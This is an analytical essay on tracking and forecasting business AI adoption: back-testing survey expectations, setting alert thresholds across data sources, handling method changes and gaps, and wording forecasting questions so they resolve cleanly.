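A back-test checks how well an indicator would have predicted what later happened. The only indicator of AI adoption that seems to have a published back-test is firms' own expectations in BTOS. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations.

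According to figures from the paper reported by TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, national expectations nearly matched later use, but expectations in finance and professional services were still too low. Because the BTOS question changed in November 2025, expectations from before the change can't be compared with use after it, which removes about half a year from the test.

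The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that expectations came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. Always predicting no change might have been as accurate, because the national rate under the old question rose from 3.7 to about 10 percent in two years, or roughly 1.5 points every six months.

The more useful test is whether expectations can reveal a turning point, and there is one encouraging case. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, notes that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend, and that actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025. The rise in expected use would have given about five months' warning. But this is a single case identified afterwards, and a forecaster in August 2024 couldn't have known whether the rise would last.

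No back-tests appear to have been published for job advertisements, payments, provider records or traces in text. Researchers have checked whether sources agree about which industries use AI most. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored large companies' annual reports and found a correlation of 0.76 with BTOS across industries. Job advertisements also agree fairly well with earnings calls. This agreement shows that the sources measure related things, but not that one of them moves before another. A high correlation also doesn't make a source reliable, since Google Flu Trends was highly correlated with the official data even in its worst season.

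A proper back-test would use only figures that were public on a given date to predict the BTOS figure six months later, then compare the errors with those of forecasts that assume no change or a continued trend. The BTOS series with the new question is about a year old and contains only two separate six-month periods, so a convincing test will take several more years.

### A monthly routine

Atkinson and O'Bryan propose measuring a fixed panel of government documents every month, and the same approach suits a panel of different sources. The monitor chooses perhaps ten sources, writes down how to calculate each reading, and saves every figure as first published. Publishers revise their series, as Google did, so anyone running a back-test later needs the original figures to see what a forecaster could have known at the time.

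Following the same firms over time can also help. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout a five-year period, so that firms joining or leaving ADP can't affect the trend in employment. But a fixed group contains no new firms, which adopt AI quickly. JPMorganChase found that 10 percent of the small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months. A monitor should therefore follow new firms separately.

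The next step is to set thresholds before looking at the data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does this for twelve measures of whether AI is transforming the American economy, such as productivity growth and electricity generation. For each measure, it uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values to expect without a transformation. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong. In July 2026, two measures gave strong evidence and four gave mild evidence. The lab uses many measures so that no single one has too much influence.

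However, it deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, which is why capital's long-rising share of income is in its strong category. That choice would be wrong for AI adoption because nearly every measure of AI use is rising, so an alert triggered by a continued trend would never stop. The threshold should apply to departures from the trend. In BTOS, for instance, recent twelve-week increases were between 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points, so a monitor might set the alert at 4 points.

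Using many sources also means more false alarms. If each of ten sources has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40,

or about five such months a year. If the monitor acts only when two sources raise an alert in the same month, the chance falls to 9 percent, or about one month a year. That assumes independent errors. Two counts of signed commits should be treated as one source, since a change to Claude Code's default settings would affect both.

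Brookings proposes merging the sources into one index instead. AI companies would report how much their models are used, converted into a common unit, "Normalized Token Equivalents", and statisticians would combine this with surveys. The index would update whenever new data arrived, like the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimate of economic growth. A surge in legal services, for example, could be an early sign of changes in demand for lawyers. This would be better than anything available now because it would measure intensity by industry. But it needs the companies' cooperation, it would miss models that firms run themselves, and a single number may not show which of its inputs changed. A monitor with such an index should keep the separate series too.

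### Breaks, gaps and follow-up

The method behind every series will change at some point, and a simple rule is not to calculate growth across the change. The monitor ends the old series, starts a new one, and switches off the alert for that source until the new series has enough readings to establish a trend. If the publisher provides figures under both methods for some period, the monitor can use the ratio between them to join the two series.

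The change in the BTOS question is the obvious case, but smaller changes in measurement are easier to miss. In December 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that a better way of detecting API purchases had raised Google's measured adoption rate from between 1 and 2 percent to about 4 percent. A monitor who read only the chart would have thought that Google's business customers had more than doubled. Counts of job advertisements may have a similar problem. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) says Lightcast's data came from about 65,000 sources, whereas Lightcast is now said to use more than 220,000. If the company added those sources over time, a count of AI jobs would have risen even if employers advertised no more of them. AI's share of all advertisements would be less affected.

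Missing readings should be left blank, because filling them with the previous value would create a false plateau, followed by a false jump when the data resumed. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, for example, BTOS published nothing new after September, as Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* noted at the time.

When two sources raise an alert, the monitor should find out why before telling anyone that AI use has surged. The easiest first step is to read the publishers' notes for changes in method, and the next is to conduct interviews. Firms often don't think of AI when asked a general question, so interviewers should go through specific tasks, such as sorting email or summarising files, and ask which software does each one and when someone first relied on the result. Software vendors are worth contacting first, since one call to the insurers' vendor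 could have accounted for two hundred firms.

The monitor should also interview some firms that triggered no alert. Without these interviews, it can't tell how many adopters the signals miss, and the 40 and 5 percent in the earlier calculation remain guesses. Audits give better answers than interviews but usually need legal powers or the firm's consent.

Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that this kind of monitoring can produce misleading accusations, and can feed an arms race if one government takes the results as proof that a rival is speeding up. They recommend publishing overall trends with their uncertainty and avoiding confident claims about single documents. The same caution applies to single firms, because a firm with an 88 percent probability of using AI still has a 12 percent chance of not using it.

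### Writing a forecasting question

A careless rule for resolving forecasts of AI adoption can reward the wrong forecaster. A question written in October 2025 might have asked whether BTOS would show at least 15 percent of firms using AI by the end of the year. The rate was about 10 percent and had risen by less than 4 points in a year, so "no" would almost certainly have been right under the old wording. Then the new wording produced a reading of 17.3 percent. A forecaster who understood AI adoption but didn't know about the change would have lost to one who had read the Census Bureau's notice about it.

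The forecasting site Good Judgment Open avoided several such problems when it asked what the overall adoption rate would be in April 2026 according to Ramp's index. It specified which chart and line to use, and that downloaded data would settle any doubt about rounding. It also specified that the figure "as first reported" would count, so later revisions couldn't change the result. But it had no rule for a change in method. Ramp changed how it tracks AI purchases that June, and the same change two months earlier might have determined the answer.

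A question about BTOS could deal with this as follows:

> What share of businesses will BTOS report as having used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, for the collection period that includes 30 June 2027? The first published figure counts, even if the survey uses a new name for AI or gives new examples of it. If the Census Bureau changes the functions covered, the two-week window or the types of business surveyed, the last figure under the old version counts, provided it is for April 2027 or later. If the Bureau publishes results for both versions, the old version counts. The question is void in all other cases, including if the figure is not available on 30 September 2027.

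The exception for names and examples is debatable, because examples can affect answers. But without it, the switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 would have voided every open question, even though the readings hardly changed. It is better to let forecasters allow for such small changes themselves. The April limit is also a compromise. The reported share has been rising by about 0.7 points a month, so a figure from April could be about 2 points lower than one from late June, and the answer ranges should be wider than that.

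Another approach is to ask forecasters whether at least two of three named series, such as BTOS, Ramp's index and a survey of workers, will rise by a fifth within a year, leaving out any series whose method changes. This would be harder to reason about, but a new questionnaire at one statistical office couldn't decide the outcome alone. The Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice since November 2025, so the probability of another change in any given year is not small and would be worth forecasting separately.
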